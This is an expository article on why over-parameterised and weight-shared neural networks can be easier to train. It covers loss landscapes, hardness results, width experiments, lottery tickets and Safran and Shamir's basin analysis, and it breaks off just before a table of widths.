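# Over-parameterisation, weight sharing and the optimisation of deep networks: why wider models can be easier to train

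## What makes a network hard to train, and what do width and weight sharing change?

Over-parameterisation means giving an artificial neural network more neurons than its task requires. Weight sharing means using the same adjustable numbers, or weights, in many parts of the network, as convolutional networks do when they process images. Researchers have credited both with making networks easier to train, although over-parameterisation adds weights and weight sharing reduces their number.

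### A small network and its training

The basic unit is the neuron. As Petersen and Zech (2024) define it in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function, the activation. The most widely used activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero: [z]₊ = max(0, z). A two-layer ReLU network with k hidden neurons then computes

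f(x) = a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + a₂[w₂·x + b₂]₊ + … + aₖ[wₖ·x + bₖ]₊

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and k is the width of the layer. For hidden neuron j, wⱼ is the list of incoming weights, bⱼ is the bias, and aⱼ is the weight on the output. The expression wⱼ·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in wⱼ and x. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one such layer into the next. We write θ for all the adjustable numbers, including the biases, and call them "the weights".

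Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer or label yᵢ. The training loss is the average error on them, most simply the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent begins at a random θ and repeats one step many times:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η, also called the step size, sets how far the weights move. Computing the gradient over every example at every step is slow with a large data set, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of the error on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. A single SGD step may well raise the overall loss, but on average the steps point the same way as a full-gradient step, and each takes far less computation.

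### How the search can fail

The loss can be pictured as the height of a surface, called the loss landscape, over all possible settings of the weights. If this surface were convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below it, gradient descent with a suitable step size would head for the lowest value. Fitting a single linear neuron by least squares is a convex problem. Adding a second layer can make the loss non-convex, as a small example from Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, shows. The network has one hidden neuron with no activation and two weights, w on the way in and v on the way out. It is trained on one example with input 1 and label 1, so the loss is (vw − 1)². The loss is zero at v = w = 1 and at v = w = −1, but it is 1 at the midpoint, v = w = 0. The squared error is convex in the network's output, but the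 loss is not convex in the weights because the output is a product of weights from different layers.

Wider networks have a further source of non-convexity. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves f unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has duplicates elsewhere in the landscape. The average of two duplicates is usually a poor setting.

None of this necessarily causes problems. In the two-weight example, gradient descent works well from most starting points. Starting at v = w = 0.5, where the loss is 0.56, one step with η = 0.1 increases both weights to 0.575 and lowers the loss to 0.45. The difficulty of training depends on which obstacles the loss landscape contains, and these have standard names.

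A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest achievable loss. A local minimum is a setting that no small change of the weights improves. A *bad minimum* (often called a "spurious local minimum" in papers) is a local minimum that is not global. The loss (vw − 1)² has no bad minima, but adding a ReLU to the same tiny network creates one. The loss becomes (1 − v[w]₊)². At w = −1, v = 1, the neuron outputs zero, the loss is 1, and small changes to the weights do not change the loss. Gradient descent that starts there stays there, although v = w = 1 would give zero loss.

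A *saddle* is a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads down. In the example without the ReLU, the point v = w = 0 is a saddle. The loss falls if v and w move together and rises if they move in opposite directions. Dauphin, Gulcehre and Ganguli (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that with many weights the main difficulty comes from saddles and the high-error plateaus around them, which can slow training so much that they look like local minima.

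A *flat region* is a stretch where the gradient is close to zero without any minimum nearby. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, illustrates it with the one-weight loss (w⁷ − 1)², a stand-in for a deep chain of neurons. The minimum is at w = 1. At w = 0.2 the slope is only about 0.0009 in magnitude, so a gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 moves w by less than 0.0001.

Gradient descent can also be slow on a loss surface with no flat regions or barriers, if the surface curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Curvature measures how sharply the surface bends in a given direction, and the *condition number* is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest non-zero one. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½(100u² + v²), which has a condition number of 100. Any step size η above 0.02 makes u overshoot by more at each step. With η = 0.01, u reaches zero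 in one step, but v shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the two curvatures were equal, a single step of the right size would bring both u and v to zero.

### The worst case, and practice

Even an algorithm cleverer than gradient descent almost certainly could not get round all of these obstacles efficiently for arbitrary data. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest considered a network with n binary inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron is a threshold unit, which outputs one of two values according to whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce a given set of labels is NP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as many well-known problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has a method for solving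 these problems whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof encodes a puzzle as training data. The puzzle is to divide a set into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls wholly inside either part. Blum and Rivest turn each element into a negative example and each listed subset into a positive one, then add a few more examples to rule out other solutions. A network with two hidden neurons can fit the data if and only if the puzzle has an answer.

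Later papers often cite this theorem for ReLU networks too, but Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, pointed out that it is not clear how to extend it to them, and proved hardness for ReLU networks directly. Finding the weights of a single ReLU neuron that minimise the squared error is NP-hard. With two neurons, it is NP-hard even to tell whether zero error is possible. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training a two-layer ReLU network remains NP-hard even with only two numbers per input, if the network's width may grow.

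Yet people train networks with far more weights every day. Safran and Shamir (2015) gave this gap between theory and practice as a prime motivation for *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*. The gap can exist because NP-hardness theorems concern the worst possible data sets, such as those that encode set-splitting puzzles, and ordinary photographs don't encode such puzzles. The theorems above also apply only to finding the best weights exactly, or weights whose error is within a fixed multiple of the lowest. When inputs and weights have length at most 1, Manurangsi and Reichman can get within a fixed additive margin of the best error in time polynomial in the input's length, though their algorithm is too slow to use.

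Hardness also depends on the particular network, and two results, neither about gradient descent, suggest that a larger one may be easier to train. Blum and Rivest left open the possibility that a different network, with a different encoding of the input, might make a hard training problem easy, and gave an example. Training a version of their three-neuron network whose output neuron computes an exclusive or is NP-complete if inputs may take three values. A single threshold neuron that also receives all products of pairs of inputs can fit every data set the small network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) shows how to construct, for any ReLU architecture of fixed size, another of the same depth that can represent at least as much and that an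 algorithm can train to the optimum in polynomial time.

### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

Before asking whether extra neurons help gradient descent, one has to say extra compared with what. The literature uses two yardsticks.

A network is over-parameterised *relative to the target* (called "overspecified" in older papers) when it has more neurons than it needs to represent the function it is meant to learn. Researchers usually study this with a teacher-student setup, in which a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels and a second network, the student, trains to match it. In one example from *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017), the teacher has 17 hidden neurons, the student has 18, and each input is a list of 17 random numbers, so the student has 306 weights where 289 would be enough. A student at least as wide as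 its teacher can always reach zero error by copying the teacher and switching off any spare neurons, so any error left after training must be a failure of optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

A network is over-parameterised *relative to the data* when it has enough neurons or weights to fit every training example exactly. Froese and Hertrich note that a two-layer ReLU network with at least as many hidden neurons as examples can fit any labels exactly, provided that no input appears twice with different labels. Their hardness theorem therefore covers only networks with fewer neurons than examples.

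With 1,000 examples, the 18-neuron student is over-parameterised relative to its target but far from over-parameterised relative to its data. Conversely, if the true function needs 5,000 neurons, a network of 1,000 neurons can fit all 1,000 examples but cannot represent the function. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) use the target-relative definition in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* and call the two notions related but distinct.

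Theorems about networks larger than their data set do not carry over to networks that learn from a small teacher network, or the reverse, because the two settings use different losses. The training loss averages the error over the n training examples, while the *population loss* averages it over every input the source of the data could produce. A typical proof for networks larger than their data set relies on the network's ability to produce any list of n outputs. This fails for the population loss, where the list is infinite and no finite network can produce every such list. Safran and Shamir (2017) study the population loss and make this point about earlier results on very large networks. With Gaussian inputs, they could write the loss as an exact formula in the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, and run gradient descent on it without any data. Such results assume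 that the labels come from a small teacher and, usually, that the inputs are Gaussian, so they do not cover a network that memorises arbitrary labels.

### Three ways to connect a layer

Weight sharing concerns how a layer connects to its input. Suppose the input consists of P patches of d numbers each, x = (x₁, …, x_P), such as small squares cut from an image, and the layer produces one output per patch and has no biases.

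In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron receives the whole input and has its own Pd weights. In a *locally connected* layer, neuron p receives only patch xₚ and has its own d weights. A *convolutional* layer applies the same d weights, called a filter, to every patch. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) write out all three networks in this form in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. In *Weight Sharing is Crucial to Successful Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) suggest d = 75 (a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in three colours) and P = 10 patches as realistic sizes.

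| Layer | Output for patch p | Weights | With P = 10, d = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | [uₚ·x]₊ | P²d | 7,500 |
| Locally connected | [wₚ·xₚ]₊ | Pd | 750 |
| Convolutional | [w·xₚ]₊ | d | 75 |

For a single filter, a locally connected network thus has Pd weights, with a separate copy for each patch, while a convolutional network has d, with one copy shared by all patches. The locally connected network still has P times as many weights when patches overlap, as in the model in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026), where a filter spans several neighbouring positions. The network that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "fully connected" has a separate filter for each patch, so it is locally connected in the sense of the table.

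A convolutional layer is a locally connected layer that applies the same filters to every patch, and a locally connected layer is a fully connected layer with most of its weights equal to zero. A fully connected network can therefore compute everything a convolutional one can, so when a convolutional network trains better, the reason is not that it can compute more functions. A convolutional layer usually applies many filters to each patch, and its width is the number of these filters, or channels. With 100 channels, the layer in the table would have 7,500 weights, as many as the fully connected one.

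Safran and Shamir's 2015 paper shows that, under certain conditions on the data, a wider network is more likely to begin training in a region where the minimum loss is low. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that, for certain targets, gradient descent succeeds with one shared filter but fails with a separate filter for each patch. Adding a neuron to the 17-neuron student adds 17 free weights, while sharing one filter across ten patches removes 675. If both changes can make training easier, the number of free weights cannot by itself determine how hard a network is to train.

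## Do wider networks train more easily in practice?

"Wider networks train more easily" can mean three things. A wider network may reach a given loss in fewer gradient steps, reach a low loss from a larger share of random starting points, or need less computation in total. It can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Doubling the width of every layer in a deep network roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers, and so the arithmetic in each step. If the wider network then needs half as many steps, its training still takes about twice as much computation.

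### The early experiment

The observation that wider networks train more easily entered the theoretical literature largely through a small experiment by Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*. They drew random 150-dimensional inputs and labelled them with a random two-layer teacher network that had 60 hidden ReLU neurons. They then used SGD to train student networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on this data. The larger students converged much faster.

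The experiment is now mainly of historical interest and is not strong evidence. It used synthetic data and one teacher size, and it measured training speed, whereas Safran and Shamir's 2017 runs with one or two spare neurons measured how often a random start succeeds. Each step of the 480-neuron student also takes about eight times the arithmetic of a step of the 60-neuron student, so faster convergence need not mean less computation overall. The larger students had more weights as well as more neurons, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped.

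### Width at a fixed number of weights

*Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, 2020) separated the effect of width from that of weight count by testing three ways of widening a network without adding weights. When each weight matrix was replaced by a product of two thinner ones, accuracy improved with width, but the replacement itself lowered accuracy so much that the result rarely beat the original network. Widening every other layer and narrowing the rest barely helped. The third method, random sparsity, worked. It widened every layer, set randomly chosen weights to zero until the number of remaining weights matched the original network's, and kept the chosen weights at zero throughout training.

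The main test used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the ImageNet data set of photographs. Width here is the number of channels in the first layer, and the number in each other layer grows in proportion.

| Width | Weights in dense network (millions) | Test accuracy, dense | Test accuracy, sparse, 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 | 68.03% | – |
| 90 | 22.8 | 69.11% | 69.56% |
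| 128 | 45.7 | 70.22% | 70.02% |
| 181 | 90.7 | 70.91% | 70.66% |
| 256 | 180.6 | 71.89% | 70.53% |

At width 181 the sparse network gained 2.63 points over the narrow one and the dense network gained 2.88, so widening the network without adding weights gave about nine tenths of the improvement. At width 256 the share fell to about two thirds. Training accuracy began to fall at around the same width as test accuracy, which suggests that very sparse networks become hard to optimise and that extra width helps only while enough connections remain.

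Golubeva and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. They compare a network at its random start with an infinitely wide one by means of a kernel, which measures, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the hidden layer responds to them. Take a two-layer ReLU network with d inputs and n hidden neurons, where each weight is non-zero with probability p. The average squared gap between its kernel and that of the infinitely wide network is approximately

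(1/4d) · [ ¼(1/√p − 1)² + (d/n)(1 − 1/π²) ]

The first term grows as the network becomes sparser, and the second shrinks as it becomes wider. With a fixed number of weights, np is constant and the gap is smallest near p = √(np/4d). For a network that starts with 8 dense neurons and takes 784-pixel images as input, this gives p ≈ 0.05 and a width of about 160. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the best accuracy came at a width close to the one that minimises the gap. This correlation comes from one small network and doesn't show that the smaller gap caused the better accuracy.

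These results compare accuracy after a fixed amount of training, not the number of steps or the amount of computation needed. The zero weights in the sparse networks saved no computation on the hardware of the time. Golubeva and colleagues also tuned the learning rate only for the smallest network, which may have lowered the accuracy of the wide dense networks and made the sparse ones look better by comparison.

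### The learning rate has to change with width

How much that matters is easiest to see in a network with one input, equal to 1, and n hidden neurons without activations. Its output is v·u, where u lists the incoming weights and v the outgoing ones. Under a common scheme each entry of u starts at a typical size of 1 and each entry of v at 1/√n. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) follows such a network through one SGD step with learning rate 1. The step changes u to u + θv and v to v + θu, where θ depends on the error and does not grow with n. Multiplying out, the new output is

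(1 + θ²) v·u + θ(u·u + v·v)

Since u·u is about n, the output changes by about θn, which is 100θ in a network of width 100 and 10,000θ in one of width 10,000. A learning rate that works for the narrow network makes training diverge in the wide one.

Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network only partly solves the problem. In a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the weights that represent individual words don't need the lower rate, and they hardly learn when it is very small. *Tensor Programs V* uses the *maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, which scales the starting weights and learning rate of each layer separately as width grows.

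Language-model runs in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) confirm the effect. Under the standard scheme, the best learning rate fell markedly as width increased. With μP, the rate chosen at width 256 remained nearly the best up to width 2,048. A learning rate that doesn't suit the model's size can waste a lot of compute. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), one optimiser used a learning rate chosen on the smallest model, and its compute efficiency fell to 0.70 times the baseline's at the largest size.

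In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of many widths with the learning rate rescaled under μP, without repeating any data in their main runs. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves. On an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough to match much wider networks over all five million images. On ImageNet and on text, the narrower networks matched the wider ones at first but later had higher loss, and this gap appeared later in training for wider networks. Once networks were sufficiently wide, extra width therefore didn't speed up early training, but it let the loss keep falling for longer on the harder tasks.

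### Transformers

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for large Transformers in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They trained language models with 3 to 24 layers and widths from 256 to 1,536, as well as translation models. Larger models reached a given validation error in fewer steps, and usually in less time on a single GPU. They advised training a very large model, stopping early, and then shrinking it. The returns diminished, however. Their six-layer translation model of width 2,048 needed fewer steps than the one of width 1,024 but took more time.

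A formula from Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, makes sense of this pattern. They varied the width of three-block Transformers from 768 to 2,048, rescaled the learning rate with μP, and trained the models to predict image data and chess moves. When the learning rate stayed constant during training, a sum of power laws described the test loss on the image data well:

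L(t, p) = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Here p is the number of weights, L₀ is the loss that no model gets below, and t is the amount of training data processed, which is proportional to the number of steps. Qiu and colleagues choose units so that the constant multipliers equal 1. Suppose for illustration that both exponents are ½ and the target loss is L₀ + 0.2.

| Weights p | Training time t | Computation p × t |
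|---|---|---|
| 50 | 291 | 14,600 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 44 | 17,800 |
| 1,600 | 33 | 52,200 |

A model with fewer than 25 weights never reaches the target, and no model, however large, reaches it in a time below 25. Larger models always need fewer steps, but total computation is lowest at a medium size. One group can therefore correctly report that larger models train faster while another correctly reports that they waste compute.

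Training time also depends on the number of processors. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to hundreds of language models trained under μP. Reaching a given loss typically takes the least computation with about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. But the largest batch that still speeds up training depended on the amount of data, not the size of the model. A small model trained on far more data can therefore use larger batches, spread over more processors, and each of its steps is quicker. They found that when both time and computation matter, a small model trained on more data can be the best choice. Li and colleagues timed their models on one processor, so they could not measure the benefit of spreading larger batches over several.

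Transformers can also grow by adding layers, and the evidence does not favour wider models over deeper ones of equal size. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 Transformers with 50 million to 2 billion weights, ranging from wide and shallow to narrow and deep, and adjusted the learning rates to size and shape. The deep models reached a lower loss for the same number of arithmetic operations but took significantly longer to train with typical open-source software. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a model with 36 layers was consistently better than a wider one with 9 layers and about the same number of weights, one billion.

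By contrast, Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that Transformers should be wider, not deeper. Among 16-layer models trained on the same amount of text, the loss fell steadily with width, from 3.929 at width 256 to 3.049 at width 1,536, while the number of weights rose from 38.5 million to 609 million. At about seven billion weights, their 32-layer model beat a 64-layer one. However, they used one peak learning rate for every shape and only one random seed, and they give the size of the 64-layer model as 6.38 billion weights in one place and 7.08 billion in another, so small differences in their results are not very reliable. Their depth comparison may also be consistent with the other two studies, since 36 layers can be better than 9 even if 64 are too many.

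### Why narrow and pruned networks are hard to train

Wide networks may do better simply because narrow ones cannot represent a good solution. To test this, *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits the training error into the lowest error the network could achieve and the further error left because training did not find that minimum. The paper proves that a two-layer network with a smooth activation can exactly fit n examples of d numbers each with only 2n/d hidden neurons, provided the inputs come from a continuous distribution. For 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, 20 neurons are enough. The theorem does not cover ReLU activations.

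An exact solution exists close to a suitable random initialisation, with no bad minima or saddles around it, yet ordinary SGD performs badly at small widths. Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights of a narrow network have to move a long way, so they can leave this favourable region and get stuck at a point with high loss. When they confined the hidden weights to the region near the initialisation, narrow networks trained significantly better. Narrow networks therefore perform badly at least partly because SGD fails to find a good solution.

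Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the small network that remains usually learns poorly if they train it from a fresh random start. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found an exception in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained the smaller network alone. They repeated this cycle to prune further. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. With the same connections but new random starting values, the subnetwork took 2.51 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss as it did with the original values, and ended half a percentage point less accurate.

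They called such subnetworks "winning tickets" and hypothesised that every large random network contains at least one. In a conjecture they labelled untested, they suggested that large networks train more easily because SGD finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, and a larger network has more subsets to choose from. If 1% of small random networks were well initialised, 100 independent draws would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and 500 draws would do so 99% of the time. Real subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent draws and these figures are only a guide.

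The clearest support comes from sparse parity problems, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of a few particular inputs are switched on, and the network has to search for the inputs that matter. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) showed in theory and experiment that wider networks learn this task from fewer examples, because extra neurons raise the chance that some start out well placed to find those inputs. A narrower network can compensate with more data, more training steps or luck.

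*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) objects that Frankle and Carbin's procedure has limited practical use because it identifies a ticket only after training the full network. This also matters for the conjecture, since showing that a good subnetwork existed at the start does not show that the full network succeeded because of it. The case is weaker for larger networks. Researchers later found tickets in them, including in Transformers, but by resetting the weights to their values after some training instead of their initial values, as *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) recounts. The random initial weights therefore do not fully explain why those networks train successfully.

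The exact starting values also matter less than the re-initialisation test suggests. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that because hidden neurons are interchangeable, a pattern of connections that suits one random start may fail on another only because the matching neurons sit in different positions. Rearranging the pattern to fit the new start significantly raised the sparse network's test accuracy on image data sets including ImageNet. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, found that a sparse network can return to the same region of good solutions if it keeps the signs of its trained weights and the settings of its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers. But those signs come from training, so they are not a property of a lucky start.

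*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) proposes many privileged subnetworks instead of one. In pretrained language models, a large enough random subset of the weights was sufficient for further training on problems with checkable answers. This does not test Frankle and Carbin's conjecture, because the full network had already done most of its learning.

Experiments by Vyas and colleagues count against the simplest version of the lottery explanation, in which width helps only by providing more attempts. The loss of their narrow networks varied too little between random starts for the spread to be visible on their plots, while the gap between narrow and wide networks was clear. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close that gap.

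## How does extra width improve the point where training starts?

According to the lottery ticket conjecture, extra width gives a network more chances of a lucky start, but the conjecture does not define a lucky start in terms of the loss landscape. Safran and Shamir had offered such a definition three years earlier, in their 2015 paper on overspecified networks. They divided the space of weights into regions where the loss has a simple shape, and calculated the probability that a random start lands in a region containing a point of low loss.

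Most of their results concern the two-layer ReLU network from the first section, without its biases. The output weight of hidden neuron j is vⱼ, and n is the number of hidden neurons, d the number of inputs and m the number of training examples. Leaving out the biases loses nothing, because a bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The starting weights of each neuron are random, independent of the other neurons' weights, and equally likely to point in any direction. The usual Gaussian initialisations meet these conditions.

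### Regions where the loss has a simple shape

A ReLU neuron behaves like a linear function while its weighted sum w·x keeps the same sign. We can therefore group settings of the weights by the sign of wⱼ·x for every hidden neuron j and training example x, and the sign of every output weight vⱼ. Settings that share all these signs, together with their boundary, form one region. The region is convex because each sign condition restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary.

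Within a region, each neuron is active on a fixed set of examples. An active neuron adds vⱼ(wⱼ·x) = (vⱼwⱼ)·x to the prediction. With zⱼ = vⱼwⱼ, every prediction is a sum of terms zⱼ·x and is therefore linear in the z's. The squared error is convex in the prediction, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss is convex in the z's. The same holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy for classification.

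The loss is still not convex as a function of the two weights w and v together, as the first section's small examples showed. But where both weights are positive, the loss (1 − v[w]₊)² of that section's one-neuron ReLU network equals (1 − z)² with z = vw, which is a parabola in z.

Because the loss is convex in the products zⱼ, each region is what Safran and Shamir call a *basin*, a closed, convex region in which every local minimum is the region's lowest point and any two points below a given loss level are joined by a path that stays below it. Such a path can be built by first rescaling both points, multiplying each wⱼ by a positive number and dividing vⱼ by the same number. This changes neither zⱼ nor any sign, so the loss stays constant and the path stays in the region. Rescaling can bring every output weight to exactly +1 or −1, and the two points then have the same output weights because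 their signs agree. A straight line between their hidden weights is therefore also a straight line in the z's, along which the convex loss never rises above the higher of its two end values. A similar argument rules out bad local minima, because if the region contained a lower point, the loss would begin to fall at once along the line in the z's that leads there.

The *basin value* is the lowest loss in the region. The one-neuron network has four regions:

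| Sign of w | Sign of v | Prediction | Basin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | zero or positive | 0 |
| + | − | zero or negative | 1 |
| − | + | zero | 1 |
| − | − | zero | 1 |

The label is 1, so only the region with both signs positive contains a good solution, and a random start lands there with probability 1/4.

Larger networks have vastly more regions. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, give a formula for the number of ways one neuron can be active on some of m examples and inactive on the rest. If the examples have no accidental linear dependence, it is

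2 · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Ten examples with three inputs each allow 92 patterns, out of 1,024 conceivable ones. Counting the sign of the output weight, each neuron has 184 possibilities, so a network with five hidden neurons has 184⁵, or about 211 billion, regions.

### Why a spare neuron does no harm

Safran and Shamir's simplest result compares a wide, randomly initialised network with the smaller networks inside it. Any k of its n neurons, with their starting weights, form a smaller network, and the basin value of the wide network is never higher than that of the smaller one.

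The proof sets every neuron outside the chosen k to zero. A neuron with w = 0 and v = 0 lies on the boundary between positive and negative for every sign in its list, and a region includes its boundary, so the other neurons can shrink to zero without leaving the region. The remaining k neurons can then move to the best point in their own region, where the wide network computes exactly what the small one would. The wide network may do even better by using its other neurons.

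So if a few neurons start well, the starting weights of the others cannot make the basin value worse. In the example with one input and one label, a network of n neurons has basin value zero if at least one neuron has both signs positive. The chance of that is 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, which is 25% with one neuron, 68% with four and 94% with ten.

### A data set that defeats a single neuron

The most striking application is to an old example of a very bad loss landscape. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, studied one neuron with a bounded output, such as the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. With the squared error, a training example with a very large input affects the shape of the error only when the weight is close to zero, because for other weights the output is already near 0 or 1 and hardly changes. Adding examples at larger and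 larger scales therefore creates new minima closer and closer to zero and leaves the old ones in place, so m examples with one input each can produce m local minima.

Auer and colleagues extended this to d inputs by using examples in which only one input is non-zero. The error is then a sum of separate functions, one for each weight, so any combination of one-weight minima is a minimum of the whole. With ten examples and two inputs there are 5 × 5 = 25 minima. In general, m examples with d inputs can produce ⌊m/d⌋ᵈ minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so 200 examples with 100 inputs can produce 2¹⁰⁰. The construction requires that no single neuron fits the examples exactly, because Auer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the error has no bad minima when one neuron can fit the data.

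Many minima need not be a problem if most of them are good. Safran and Shamir therefore built a version for a single ReLU neuron, whose output is unbounded, and calculated the chance of a bad start. For each of the d inputs, they use two examples in which only that input is non-zero. In the first, the input is 1/2 and the label is √(2ε), where ε is a small number (with ε = 0.01, the label is about 0.14). In the second, the input is −1 and the label is 1.

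With a positive weight, the neuron can fit the example with input 1/2 but outputs zero on the other, so the best positive weight, 0.28, gives an average error of 0.5. With a negative weight, it can fit the other example, which has label 1, and misses only the small label, so the best negative weight, −1, gives an average error of 0.01. There is one minimum on each side of zero. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ minima, and each starting weight is equally likely to have the right or the wrong sign. With 100 inputs, the chance that all the signs are right is about one in 10³⁰. Typically about half are wrong, and the basin value is then about 0.26, although the neuron can achieve 0.01. The chance of a basin value below 1/8 is at most e^(−d/16), or 0.2% for d = 100.

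Now train a two-layer network with n hidden neurons on the same data. Take all the examples in which input j is the non-zero one and is positive. On these, the network's output is the input multiplied by a single number,

p = v₁[w₁ⱼ]₊ + v₂[w₂ⱼ]₊ + … + vₙ[wₙⱼ]₊

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of neuron i on input j. The loss on this group is convex in p, so some best value p* exists. The starting region contains a point with p = p* if at least one neuron has a positive weight on input j and an output weight with the same sign as p*, because the other neurons' weights on input j can shrink to zero. A random neuron meets each of these two conditions with probability 1/2, so it meets both with probability 1/4 and fails with probability 3/4. All n neurons fail with probability (3/4)ⁿ.

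The examples with a negative value of input j form another group, for which the same reasoning holds with a negative weight. There are 2d groups, and because each one depends on its own set of weights, the network can fit them all at once. The chance that at least one group lacks a suitable neuron is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Hence

P(the starting region contains a global minimum) ≥ 1 − 2d(3/4)ⁿ

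This holds for every data set in which each example has only one non-zero input, whatever the labels. For the data with two examples per input, we can calculate the exact chance. Every label is positive, so only neurons with positive output weights help. If there are K such neurons, each input needs a positive weight to at least one of them and a negative weight to at least one other. This happens for all d inputs with probability (1 − 2^(1−K))ᵈ. Averaging over K gives the last column below, for d = 100.

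| Hidden neurons | Guaranteed chance of a good region | Exact chance for the two-example data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 6% |
| 20 | 37% | 71% |
| 30 | 96% | 97% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The guarantee is uninformative below 19 neurons, loose at 20, and nearly exact from 30 onwards. Multiplying the number of inputs, d, by 100 requires only about 16 more neurons for the same guarantee, since (3/4)¹⁶ is about 1/100. The wide network also reaches a lower loss than the single neuron could, because two neurons, one with positive weights and one with negative weights, fit the data exactly.

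Data with a single non-zero input per example are rare in practice, and Safran and Shamir do not offer this as a model of real training. They use it to show that an example built to be hard for a small network can become easy when the network has a few more neurons. This does not show that a few extra neurons would have the same effect on every hard example.

### Data with few dimensions

For more general data, Safran and Shamir assume that some two-layer network with k hidden neurons fits every training example exactly. This is a teacher-student setup in all but name. They also assume that every input has length at most 1, and that each neuron of the fitting network has a product |v|·‖w‖ (the size of its output weight times the length of its weight vector) of at most B. The width they need depends on the rank r of the data, which is the number of independent directions that the inputs span.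 They define

p = 1/(2π(r−1)) · [ (√ε/(kB)) · √(1 − ε/(4k²B²)) ]^(r−1)

For any c ≥ 2, a network with c⌈k/p⌉ hidden neurons then starts in a region with basin value at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−ck/4).

The quantity p is a lower bound on the chance that a random neuron starts where it can approximate one particular neuron of the fitting network. It must have the right output sign, and its region must contain a weight vector within distance √ε/k of that neuron's weight vector. If each of the k neurons has such a counterpart, each counterpart's error on an input of length at most 1 is at most √ε/k. The errors sum to at most √ε, so the squared error is at most ε. The remaining neurons can be switched off.

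The difficulty comes from the exponent r − 1, because random directions in a high-dimensional space rarely fall close to a given one. With k = 2, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and c = 2, the formula gives the following widths.

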